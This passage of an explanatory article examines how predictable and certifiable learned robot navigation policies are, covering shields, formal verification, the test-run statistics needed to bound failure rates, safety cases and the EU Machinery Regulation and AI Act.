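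The program's high success rate on the BARN maps doesn't depend on the whole navigator being readable. Gu and colleagues also tested a combination in which the program set the intermediate goals and an opaque learned policy steered the robot. This combination succeeded in 86.0% of runs, nearly as often as the full program (88.3%) and far more often than the learned policy alone (71.3%). It timed out in 4.5% of runs, compared with 21.0% for the learned policy alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from a good strategy for getting round obstacles. The full program collided in 10.0% of runs and the learned policy alone in 7.7%, a difference within the variation between tests.

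Gu and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with plots of the scores, not with a test of what people can forecast.

### Explaining decisions to bystanders

Most people who meet a robot will never see its program, so other researchers have tried to explain single decisions as they happen. In *Immersive Explainability*, de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people a simulated robot in virtual reality and outlined the objects that most influenced the robot. Its network received 15 lidar readings and the goal's position, and it controlled forward speed and turning.

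The outlines came from attributions, which are numbers for how strongly each input affects an output. For lidar reading i, the attribution was

gᵢ = ∂(forward speed) / ∂(reading i)

If gᵢ is large and positive, the robot would speed up if the object on that beam were slightly further away. A program took the absolute value of each gᵢ, rescaled the results so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1, and drew thicker outlines around objects with higher values.

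In each trial, the robot drove for three seconds and stopped. One second later the outlines disappeared, and the participant ranked five objects by their importance to the robot. Everyone did 12 trials in each of four conditions: with the outlines, with the lidar beams drawn in the air, with both and with neither.

The researchers compared each ranking with the order given by the attributions, using Kendall's τ:

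τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The average was 0.52 with outlines and 0.42 without. Five objects make ten pairs, so, ignoring ties, people put about 7.6 pairs in the right order with outlines and 7.1 without. This gain is small, given that the outlines displayed the same attributions that defined the right answer. People did fairly well without outlines, perhaps because they assumed that close objects in front of the robot mattered most.

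Separately, de Heuvel and colleagues asked participants after each condition to rate how well they felt they could perceive, understand and predict what the robot was doing, with two questions on each. The combined score, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.6 with no display, 5.5 with the outlines, 5.5 with the beams and 5.6 with both.

The beams raised this score as much as the outlines did but had no significant effect on the rankings. They show what the robot can detect but not how it will respond. A display can evidently make people feel they understand a robot better without helping them judge which objects influence it. Neither display significantly changed people's ratings of their trust in the robot.

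The outlines also omit much of the information needed for a forecast. They explain forward speed but not turning, so they don't show on which side the robot will pass a box. They also omit the attribution's sign, so an object that slows the robot looks the same as one that speeds it up. Because the values are stretched, some beam always gets the top value, even when no reading matters much. An attribution also describes only the effect of small changes. If a robot has already stopped in front of a wall, moving the wall 1 cm closer may change nothing. The wall's attribution is then zero, even though the wall made the robot stop.

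### What a test of forecasts would look like

In a direct test, the robot would stop two metres before a box, and people would say which side they expect it to pass on and how sure they are. The robot would then drive on, showing whether they were right. The maze study by Lepers and colleagues, in which people pressed a key to predict every move, is a good model.

The test would compare people who see the explanation with people who only watch the robot for the same length of time, because watching also teaches its habits. It should end with new scenes in which nobody sees an explanation, to find out whether people have learned something general. The researchers should also score confidence, because if an explanation raises it from 60% to 90% while the share of correct forecasts stays at 60%, people may step into the robot's path when they would otherwise have waited.

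Such a test is feasible. Researchers would need about 290 independent forecasts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% correct. The virtual-reality study collected 24 × 12 = 288 rankings in each of its conditions. Forecasts by the same person aren't independent, so researchers would need somewhat more than 290.

### Looking inside a network with memory

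Researchers can also examine a network's internal signals. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, a study with 262 runs of a real robot. The robot used camera images, distance readings and estimates of its own position. Its network's memory was a list of numbers, updated about three times a second. The network chose among 28 combinations of forward and turning speed.

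The network succeeded in 92.5% of real runs after training in a simulator that imitated how the real robot accelerates and brakes, while a version trained with instant changes of speed succeeded in 10%. To test whether the network had learned how the robot moves, the researchers changed the simulated robot's responses, for example by making it slower to reach a commanded speed. Success fell almost as much as when they added errors to the robot's measurements of its own movement. They concluded that the network probably predicts the robot's next position from a learned model of motion and then corrects the prediction with sensor readings.

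They also trained probes, small separate models that each predict a particular fact from the memory. One probe reconstructed a map of the 3 × 3 m area around the robot quite accurately. Another used only the memory at one moment to predict where the robot would be about six seconds later, with an average error of 0.77 m in unseen simulated buildings. A third had an error of 0.44 m, but it also received the goal and one of the robot's later actions, which nobody would know in advance.

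The 0.77 m error is the closest result so far in this section to a measure of forecastability. The memory contains some information about where the robot is going, and a program could project the predicted position onto the floor. A robot with a top speed of 1 m/s could be several metres away in six seconds, so a forecast with this error is useful for keeping an area clear. It isn't accurate enough to show which side of a box the robot will pass if the two routes are 0.6 m apart. When both sides are equally likely, a probe trained to minimise average error may even predict a position between the two routes, inside the box. To be worth installing, the probe would also have to be more accurate than a simple forecast that the robot will keep its present speed and direction.

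Erasing the memory made the real robot forget where it had been and get stuck. Its success rate fell from 100% to 85% when the researchers erased the memory every 30 seconds, to 80% at every 10 seconds and to 75% at every 3 seconds. Each setting had at most 20 runs, so the differences between the three intervals are weak evidence. Near the goal, however, the memory was harmful, which few designers would have expected from reading the network's structure. The robot tended to stop too early, and it succeeded in only 40% of runs if the researchers didn't clear its memory in the last two metres.

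The network also estimates how much reward the robot can still earn. In one run, people blocked the doorway on the robot's route. The estimate fell while the robot looked for a way round, then jumped as soon as it turned back. An operator could perhaps use a falling estimate as a warning that the robot may soon change its route, but this was a single run.

Janny and colleagues found no evidence of correct long-term plans. The robot sometimes committed to routes that a person would quickly have recognised as hopeless, a fault they call "tunnel vision". If the robot's memory contains no plan for its whole route, a better probe wouldn't help an observer forecast that route. The observer would have to know the building and guess which sensor readings the robot will get.

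### Training with designers' rules

Designers can also leave the network unread and restrict its behaviour. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, wrote down three habits that they didn't want in a Turtlebot:

- turning left and then right, or right and then left, without driving forward in between
- turning more than 180 degrees in one direction
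- turning when the goal is straight ahead and the way is clear

They wrote each rule as a scenario, a short program that follows the robot's actions and blocks some of them. After a left turn, for example, the first scenario blocks right turns until the robot drives forward. During training the robot can still take a blocked action, but each one counts as a violation. The training program then maximises roughly

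α × reward − Σ λₖ × (violations of rule k − permitted violations of rule k)

The training method raises λₖ, the weight of the penalty for breaking rule k, while the robot breaks that rule too often. In earlier methods of this kind, the penalties could grow so large that the robot stopped learning its task. Corsi and colleagues therefore kept the weight of the reward, α, no lower than half of the total, and applied the rules only after the robot had succeeded in over 60% of its last 100 episodes.

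Policies trained without the rules succeeded in about 87% of episodes. Per episode, they turned back and forth about 13 times, turned too far about 3 times and turned needlessly about 17 times. With the rules, all three behaviors almost disappeared and success rose to about 95%, possibly because the robot wasted fewer steps.

The researchers then used the solver Marabou to check 60 policies of each kind, all with a success rate of at least 85%. For those trained on the reward alone, it found violations in 171 of 180 checks and ran out of time on the other nine, so it proved no rule for any of them. The results for the policies trained with the rules were:

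| Rule against | Holds | Violated | No answer within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning back and forth | 38 | 22 | 0 |
| Turning more than 180 degrees | 41 | 0 | 19 |
| Turning when the way is clear | 34 | 9 | 17 |

The rules therefore made the policies behave more as expected, both in runs and over whole sets of observations, though 22 policies can still turn back and forth somewhere. Knowing the rules should also help an observer predict the next action. With three possible actions, the uncertainty about the next one is at most 1.58 bits. After a left turn, a policy that follows the first rule can only turn left again or drive forward, which leaves at most 1 bit. When the goal is straight ahead and the way is clear, it can only drive forward.

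The method changed the robot's behaviour directly, as training for a low entropy rate does, but made the networks no easier to read. This is strong evidence against the claim that opacity is the main cause of unpredictable behaviour. To use the method, designers have to know which behaviours they want to prevent and how to write them as scenarios. Corsi and colleagues tested up to three rules and left larger sets for later work.

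### Shields and the need for a safe alternative

Penalizing rule violations during training makes them rarer but doesn't prevent them all. A shield checks every action and replaces those that would break a rule. This prevents all violations if the shield's rules and its model of the robot are right and it has an alternative that breaks no rule, but there may not be one.

Suppose a shield enforces the first two of these rules and a rule against collisions. The Turtlebot enters a dead end and turns left six times to face the way it came, but a person now stands in its way. The shield then blocks all three of the Turtlebot's actions, because driving forward would hit the person, a seventh left turn would exceed 180 degrees, and a right turn would reverse the previous turn.

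In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) check for such traps before the robot drives. A set of rules is realizable if, for every observation and every permitted history, at least one action satisfies all of them. If the check fails, the designers have to change the rules or the robot. The method works with continuous speeds, so the shield can choose the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. The shield can also take earlier steps into account. One rule, meant to prevent loops, divides the floor into regions and forbids the robot to return to a region for a set number of steps.

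In Kim and colleagues' mapless navigation task, the policy without a shield succeeded in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. They report that the shield ensured safety without reducing the success rate. Even turning every collision into a success would have raised that rate to only 99.3%. The guarantee against collisions holds only if the lidar detects the obstacle and the robot moves as the model assumes.

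A shield that checks every action is slow. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple simulation where an agent moves towards a target among obstacles. They chose the five best of more than 250 policies. None of the five had collided in 100 test runs, but a solver showed that all of them could break the collision rule. In further tests, the policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and none with it. The shield replaced between 5.3% and 11.0% of their actions and increased computing time 31 to 40 times.

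To reduce that overhead, they use ε-ProVe to find regions of the input space that are probably safe, then check those regions with Marabou. The shield is active only where Marabou has not confirmed that the policy always follows the rule.

### Safer motion that is harder to forecast

A shield that overrides a robot's actions can surprise people who have learned how the robot usually moves. Suppose an observer can forecast every action of the unshielded policy but doesn't know about the shield. If the shield replaces 5.3% to 11.0% of the actions, the observer will be wrong about 5 to 11 times in 100 steps. Most of these errors will probably occur near obstacles, where people most need to know what the robot will do.

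Choosing the closest safe action can also magnify small differences in what the policy proposes. For example, a shield might accept only steering angles of at least 20 degrees to either side when a box is straight ahead. If the policy proposes 2 degrees to the left, the robot steers 20 degrees to the left, but if it proposes 1 degree to the right, the robot steers 20 degrees to the right. A 3-degree difference in the proposal becomes a 40-degree difference in steering. The shield makes the robot safer, because without it the robot would have hit the box both times, but a tiny change in a lidar reading can now determine which side the robot passes on.

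Designers can avoid this by making the shield steer left whenever both sides are safe. When the policy proposes 1 degree to the right, the correction is then only slightly larger, at 21 degrees instead of 19, and everyone can predict which side the robot will take. A separate certified stop function would remove the choice of side, but the robot might then stay in front of the box permanently.

Rules that depend on the past can also make a robot harder to predict. If a robot may not return to a region it has just left, it can take different actions on two visits to the same place with the same lidar readings. A person who arrives between those visits doesn't know the robot's history and can't tell which action to expect. But the rule makes behaviour more predictable for the designers, because it prevents an endless loop within the set number of steps.

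If a shield keeps the robot at least 30 cm from every obstacle it detects, staff also know where the robot won't go, even if they can't forecast its exact path. With verification-guided shielding, designers know in advance which observations could trigger an override, and they could have a warning light turn on whenever the robot encounters one.

To find out whether the shield helps or hurts predictability overall, the designers would test the same scenes with and without it. They would count wrong forecasts separately for people who know the rule and people who don't, measure the largest gap between runs from neighbouring starting points, and record where each override happened. If the overrides cluster at one doorway, moving a cabinet may improve predictability more than retraining the network.

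## Why opaque policies are harder to certify

Designers can test a shield themselves and keep it if they like the results. But before a hospital lets the robot drive among patients, an outside assessor may have to accept it as well. Certification is this formal acceptance that a system meets stated safety requirements. The argument that it is harder for a policy nobody can read has four premises:

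1. An assessor needs evidence that the robot meets its requirements throughout its operating conditions.
2. For conventional software, part of this evidence comes from tracing each requirement to code that somebody has reviewed.
3. Nobody can trace a requirement to a network's weights in this way.
4. Testing alone can't fill the gap at the failure rates that assessors demand.

If all four are true, an opaque policy needs some other kind of evidence, but it isn't necessarily more dangerous than a readable one.

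### The conditions that the evidence has to cover

Suppose the requirement is that the robot never drives into a person. The assessor wants to know whether this is true in a narrow corridor, beside a glass door and when a visitor steps out of a lift. Nobody can list every such situation for any machine, so in practice manufacturers limit the conditions of use. They might offer the robot only for corridors at least 2 m wide, without stairs or glass doors, and provide evidence that it meets the requirement there. Engineers call these conditions an operational design domain.

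An assessor could also accept a higher failure rate. *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023) reports that the US Department of Defense does not demand perfection from unmanned systems, and cares more about whether operators understand a system and get accurate predictions of its performance. A robot that bumps into a trolley once in 1,000 runs may be good enough for moving laundry at walking pace, but its maker would still have to show that the rate is no higher.

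### Tracing a requirement to code

Suppose a robot must not drive forward when an obstacle straight ahead is less than 18.5 cm away. In an ordinary program, one line might compare the middle lidar reading with 0.185 m and block forward movement if the reading is smaller. A reviewer can find this line, check that nothing later in the program cancels it, and note which test covers it. If a programmer deletes the line, the next review will show that no code implements the requirement.

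The Turtlebot policy has 483 adjustable numbers, and none of them represents 18.5 cm. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024) describe the same difficulty in aviation in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*. Many weights combine to produce each action, and people find it hard to understand the combination. They write that aviation's certification standards, which predate machine learning, rely heavily on predictability and explainability. The European aviation agency's first guidance on machine learning, from 2023, covered only supervised learning, in which a network learns from given data rather than by trial and error.

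The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, defines source code as software in a programming language, "unambiguous and understandable to humans". The program that reads the Turtlebot's lidar fits this definition. A list of 483 weights doesn't, although the definition doesn't forbid such a list.

Readable code is weaker evidence than it may seem. The path follower that Jestel and colleagues tested did well at 1 m/s but failed in most runs at 2 m/s. Only the speed setting differed, so a reviewer could have approved every line without knowing that the robot would crash at 2 m/s. Classical planners also get stuck, and many depend on tuned weights, as the readable navigator by Gu and colleagues does.

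Readable code makes repairs easier to check. If a path follower fails at 2 m/s, an engineer can lower one setting and know that the rest of the program is unchanged, whereas retraining a network may change its response to any observation. Tracing the code gives an assessor evidence about single decisions and the effect of a change, but both readable and learned controllers need tests to show how they behave over a whole run.

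### Proof without reading the network

A solver can prove that a network follows a rule even if nobody understands how the network works. For a single rule, such a proof is stronger evidence than a code review, because a reviewer can overlook an exception.

However, the assessor then needs a complete set of rules, because a short list may still permit a policy that always drives forward. A list for a hospital would have to cover beds, swing doors and people on crutches. Some requirements can't be written in terms of the policy's inputs. "Don't stop in front of a fire exit" is an example, because none of the Turtlebot's nine inputs shows where the fire exits are.

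Solvers also work only on fairly small networks, so designers may have to simplify the task. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) simplified a docking problem and then proved that the spacecraft always reaches a docking region around another craft. They cut the network's two hidden layers from 256 units each to 20, reduced the largest starting distance from 150 m to 5 m, and replaced the round docking region with a square inside it, because the solver needs straight edges. Several other methods, which calculate all the states the craft could reach, gave no useful guarantee on the same problem.

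The proof relies on a measure of distance to the target that keeps shrinking. This works for a spacecraft with nothing in its way. But a ground robot in a dead end has to drive away from its goal, which increases that distance, and a better measure of progress would require a map.

### How many test runs it would take

The acceptable failure rate depends on the possible harm. For air transport, Ribeiro and colleagues propose four levels, from minor problems that a human operator can handle to catastrophes that could kill many people, with more evidence required at each level. For robots, the acceptable rate also depends on the size of the fleet. A hundred delivery robots that each make 30 runs a day make about 1.1 million runs a year. If 1% of runs ended in a harmful collision, there would be 30 collisions a day, compared with about one a year at a rate of one in a million.

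The number of test runs follows from the 3/n bound, which comes from a short calculation. If a robot fails in a share p of its runs, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. The table applies this to one robot that drives day and night and takes five minutes per run.

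| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 29 years |

If the robot fails once during the test, it takes 4.7 million runs to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a million. With two failures, it takes 6.3 million runs.

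A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time could finish 3 million runs in about ten days. But the bound would then apply to the simulated robot, and a real one may collide more often, as the Jackal did in the tests by He and colleagues.

The bound also covers only the conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose they never included a glass door, but the robot encounters one in 1 of every 200 real runs and hits it every time. Its real failure rate is then at least 0.5%, no matter how many test runs it completed without a failure.

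The runs have to be independent as well. If testers repeat ten layouts 30 times each, and the layout alone decides whether the robot fails, the 300 runs give only ten independent results. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 26% instead of 1%.

Designers can also spoil the test by using it to choose the policy. Suppose they test 780 policies for 300 runs each, and every policy has a true failure rate of 1%. About 38 will finish without a failure by luck. If the designers pick one of these and present its 300 runs as evidence, the assessor will wrongly believe that its failure rate is below 1%. The designers therefore need to test the policy they pick again, on new runs.

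When a policy is retrained, the count of test runs starts again from zero. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that retraining can change the weights throughout a policy, making it a new model that must be certified again if safety depends on it. Even a brief round of extra training can change a policy's behavior, and some Turtlebot policies broke a turning rule that an earlier version had satisfied. A company that retrains its robots every month and wants to show a failure rate of one in a million each time would need 36 million test runs a year.

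### Leaving safety to a separate stop function

A manufacturer can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the robot two separate systems. The policy controls where the robot drives, and a certified stop function halts the wheels whenever a laser scanner detects something in a zone around the robot. The assessor then needs evidence about the scanner, the brakes and a small amount of logic. The policy can stay opaque because the stop function overrides it whenever the robot drives towards something the scanner can detect.

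Engineers can work out the size of the zone from the robot's motion, without reading the policy or predicting what it will do. Suppose the robot drives at 1 m/s, the stop function reacts within 0.2 seconds, and the brakes slow the robot by 1 m/s every second. The robot covers 0.2 m before it starts to brake and 0.5 m while braking, so it needs 0.7 m to stop. Stopping takes 1.2 seconds, in which a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.8 m. The zone therefore has to reach 2.5 m ahead of the robot.

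A stopped robot can still cause harm. It might stop in the doorway of a ward during a fire, or between the doors of a lift. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop button to stop the machine as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and to back up other safeguards rather than replace them. The same concern applies to an automatic stop, and where the robot stops depends on where the policy took it.

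Some dangerous behaviour never triggers the stop. If a robot keeps turning left and right in front of an emergency exit, people can't get out, but the scanner doesn't stop the robot because it isn't about to hit anything. Most of the Turtlebot policies could alternate in this way. A manufacturer could add a timer that calls a member of staff when the robot hasn't come closer to its goal for two minutes, and could mark the exits so that the robot can detect them, but these additions only cover hazards that somebody has thought of.

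### Safety cases and hazard analysis

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe in a given environment. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) outlines one for reinforcement learning but leaves the evidence to later work. The main claim is supported by four others: the system is in a safe configuration, it can change its behaviour safely as it learns, it can move safely into a fail-safe state, and that state is itself safe. For the hospital robot, the last two claims would cover braking and the place where it comes to rest.

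They were mainly concerned with systems that keep learning during use, whose decisions may therefore change over time. The Turtlebot policy doesn't have this problem, because its weights stay fixed after training. They also note that a wrong decision need not be unsafe. For example, a robot that takes the longer way round a wall has made a mistake but hasn't hurt anyone.

To fill in a safety case, engineers first have to find the hazards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a common method, examines how each control action could lead to harm. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, adapted it to reinforcement learning. The analysis considers four ways in which an action can be unsafe. Applied to the Turtlebot's left turn, they might look like this:

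| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The robot doesn't take the action | It drives on towards a wall |
| It takes the action in the wrong situation | It turns left towards an obstacle close on its left |
| It takes the action too early or too late | It turns when it no longer has room |
| It stops the action too soon | It drives on before it faces clear of a door frame |

The original method is meant for systems with separate parts that pass commands to each other. A learned policy goes straight from sensor readings to actions, so the analysts first divide its task into subtasks by hand. They then disturb the sensors, the actions or the surroundings to see which hazards occur. In their example, a drone succeeded in 100% of runs under normal conditions, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. After they added wind to the training, success in wind rose to 95%. They don't report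 the number of runs behind these rates, and a 95% success rate still means one failure in 20 runs. The analysis showed the designers what to add to the training, which is different from showing an assessor that the drone is safe.

### ROVER: checking a regulator's rules on recorded runs

Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, start from the position of a regulator who can watch a robot but can't inspect its software. The regulator writes rules about how behaviour unfolds over time, and a program checks them on recorded runs. One rule for a TurtleBot3, a small robot with 24 lidar readings, is that it must not linger near obstacles:

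always: if the distance to an obstacle is below 0.5 m, then it is at least 0.5 m again at some point within 50 steps

The program also calculates by how much each run satisfies or breaks the rule. If the robot spends 50 steps near a wall and never gets further from it than 0.42 m, the result is 0.42 − 0.50 = −0.08 m. A regulator can therefore distinguish slight violations from serious ones and look at the average and the worst case separately.

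This measures agreement with expectation, where the regulator's rules define the expected behaviour. It suits problems that only show up over time. For example, a robot that oscillates next to a wall may be safe at every step, but it breaks the rule against lingering.

The original policy did poorly on all three rules. The designers then changed the reward to encourage smoother turns and more distance from obstacles, and trained the policy for a few hundred more episodes.

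| Rule | Runs that satisfied it before | Runs that satisfied it after |
|---|---|---|
| Return to gentle steering within 50 steps of a sharp turn | 9% | 36% |
| Reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

Sakano and colleagues acknowledge that the original policy was under-trained, so the extra episodes might have improved it even with the old reward. They didn't test this. They report an average gain of 43.8% over these rules and three more in a racing game, but their tables give an average of 39.5 percentage points. The reported figure is higher because they count the rise from 9% to 36% as 53 points instead of 27. Their evidence from the real robot is a comparison of two drawn paths, and the later one is smoother.

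Even after retraining, the policy broke the steering rule in nearly two thirds of runs, so no regulator could have accepted it under these rules. Sakano and colleagues leave open how to choose runs that cover the operating conditions or reveal rare failures. Even if a rule held in all of 100 runs, the policy might still break it in up to 3% of runs.

### CORE-RL: accepting a policy by statistics

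*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical buyer deciding whether to accept a supplier's policy. The buyer can send observations to the policy and receive actions, but can't see the network or its training. The buyer runs the policy many times and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. If the bound is at most 5%, the policy passes.

A run counts as a failure if the robot misses its task or exceeds its safety budget, a limit on the total penalty for unsafe behaviour. Because both conditions count, a robot can't pass by standing still. The results below are for a simulated robot that drives to goals among hazards, with 10,000 runs per policy. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO, and the Lagrangian versions of both train policies to limit the safety penalty.

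| Algorithm | Missed the task | Exceeded the safety budget | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | Fails |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Fails |
| TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% | Fails |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Passes |

A buyer who considered only whether a policy completed the task would have preferred PPO or TRPO, which always completed it. Across this task and two others, two of the twelve policies passed.

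The researchers tested every policy at nine noise settings and wanted all nine bounds to be correct together with 90% confidence. This requires about 98.9% confidence for each bound, which raises it from 3/n to 4.5/n. Ten thousand runs without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 in 2,200, rather than 1 in 3,300.

A policy that tolerates noise in its actions may not tolerate noise in its sensor readings. When the researchers added noise scaled to 10% of each action's range, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy still failed in only 3.0% of runs. With the same level of noise in its sensor readings, it failed in 68%. A buyer would therefore have to check that the real sensors are much more accurate than that.

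A pass mark of 5% is also far too lenient for the hospital. Its 100 robots make 3,000 runs a day, so a policy that passes could still lead to up to 150 failures a day. The safety budget in these tests was 100 per run, four times the limit that the Lagrangian algorithms used in training. A buyer can set a stricter pass mark and a smaller budget using the same calculation, but this needs more test runs. All the tests took place in simulation, and GS and colleagues say the method still needs a trial in real use.

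### What European law requires of mobile robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. A manufacturer who places a robot on the market before that date follows the directive. The regulation exempts machines built specially for research and temporary use in laboratories, but it would normally cover a delivery robot in a hospital.

How a manufacturer has to prove that the robot complies depends on whether the learned part performs a safety function (one that serves a protective measure against some risk) and whether its behaviour evolves by itself. Part A of the law's first annex lists safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, confirms that these require third-party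 assessment. Logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people are in Part B and follow other procedures.

| Design | Likely treatment from January 2027 |
|---|---|
| A separate scanner stops the robot, and the policy only steers | Scanner and stop logic in Part B, policy not in Part A |
| The policy alone protects people and keeps learning during use | Part A, with compulsory assessment by a third party |
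| The policy alone protects people, with weights fixed after training | Unclear, because the law's definitions don't include "self-evolving" |

The last row describes most policies in the navigation literature. A network with fixed weights doesn't evolve on a plain reading, but a regulator could argue that its behaviour evolved during training, which would put the network in Part A.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its own duties for high-risk systems, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products.

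Machinery is no longer among those products. The amendment moved it to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary, explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, it must do so in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, notes that until then manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery rules.

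The same amendment narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. A system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it only provides automation or convenience. A manufacturer could therefore describe a policy as mere automation even if it prevents most collisions in practice. An assessor can check this description by asking whether the robot would still stop in time if the policy chose the worst possible action at every step. If it would, the description is fair.

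ISO 3691-4 sets safety requirements for driverless industrial trucks, such as automated pallet carriers, and ISO 13482 sets them for personal care robots, including mobile ones that fetch and carry. A hospital delivery robot may not clearly belong to either group. Following a standard is voluntary, but if the EU has officially referenced it for a legal requirement, a machine that meets the standard is presumed to meet that requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

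### Where the law asks for predictability

Most of the Machinery Regulation's rules on control systems are about preventing harm, but a few also require some predictability. Machines must not start unexpectedly, and autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic must, where relevant, communicate to operators what they are going to do and why, in a way operators can understand. This second rule comes close to requiring forecastability.

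The duty applies only to operators, whom the law defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. This includes someone who wipes down the robot, but not a visitor or someone who only mops the corridor. A manufacturer could fulfil the duty with a message on a control-room screen, which would not help a visitor tell on which side the robot will pass.

Self-evolving autonomous machines must also stay within a "defined task and movement space". This is a broad form of agreement with expectation, because the manufacturer has to specify in advance where the robot may go and what it may do there. The rule is awkward for a mapless robot, which has no map of where that space ends. CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery makers, describes two solutions for field robots: physical borders and obstacle detection. In a hospital, doors could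 serve as physical borders, but someone would have to keep them closed.

For the same machines, manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year. The Turtlebot policy would suit this requirement well because it is deterministic. Recording nine numbers per step is enough to reproduce every decision after an accident, even if nobody can explain the decision from the weights.

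The rules on control systems don't require a robot to take the same route every time or to pass a box on the side that people expect. A robot that chooses left or right at random can comply if both routes are safe and stay within its permitted space. A hospital that wants more predictable behaviour can specify the test scenes, expected behaviour, tolerance and number of runs in the purchase contract, and can require the supplier to repeat the tests after every retraining.
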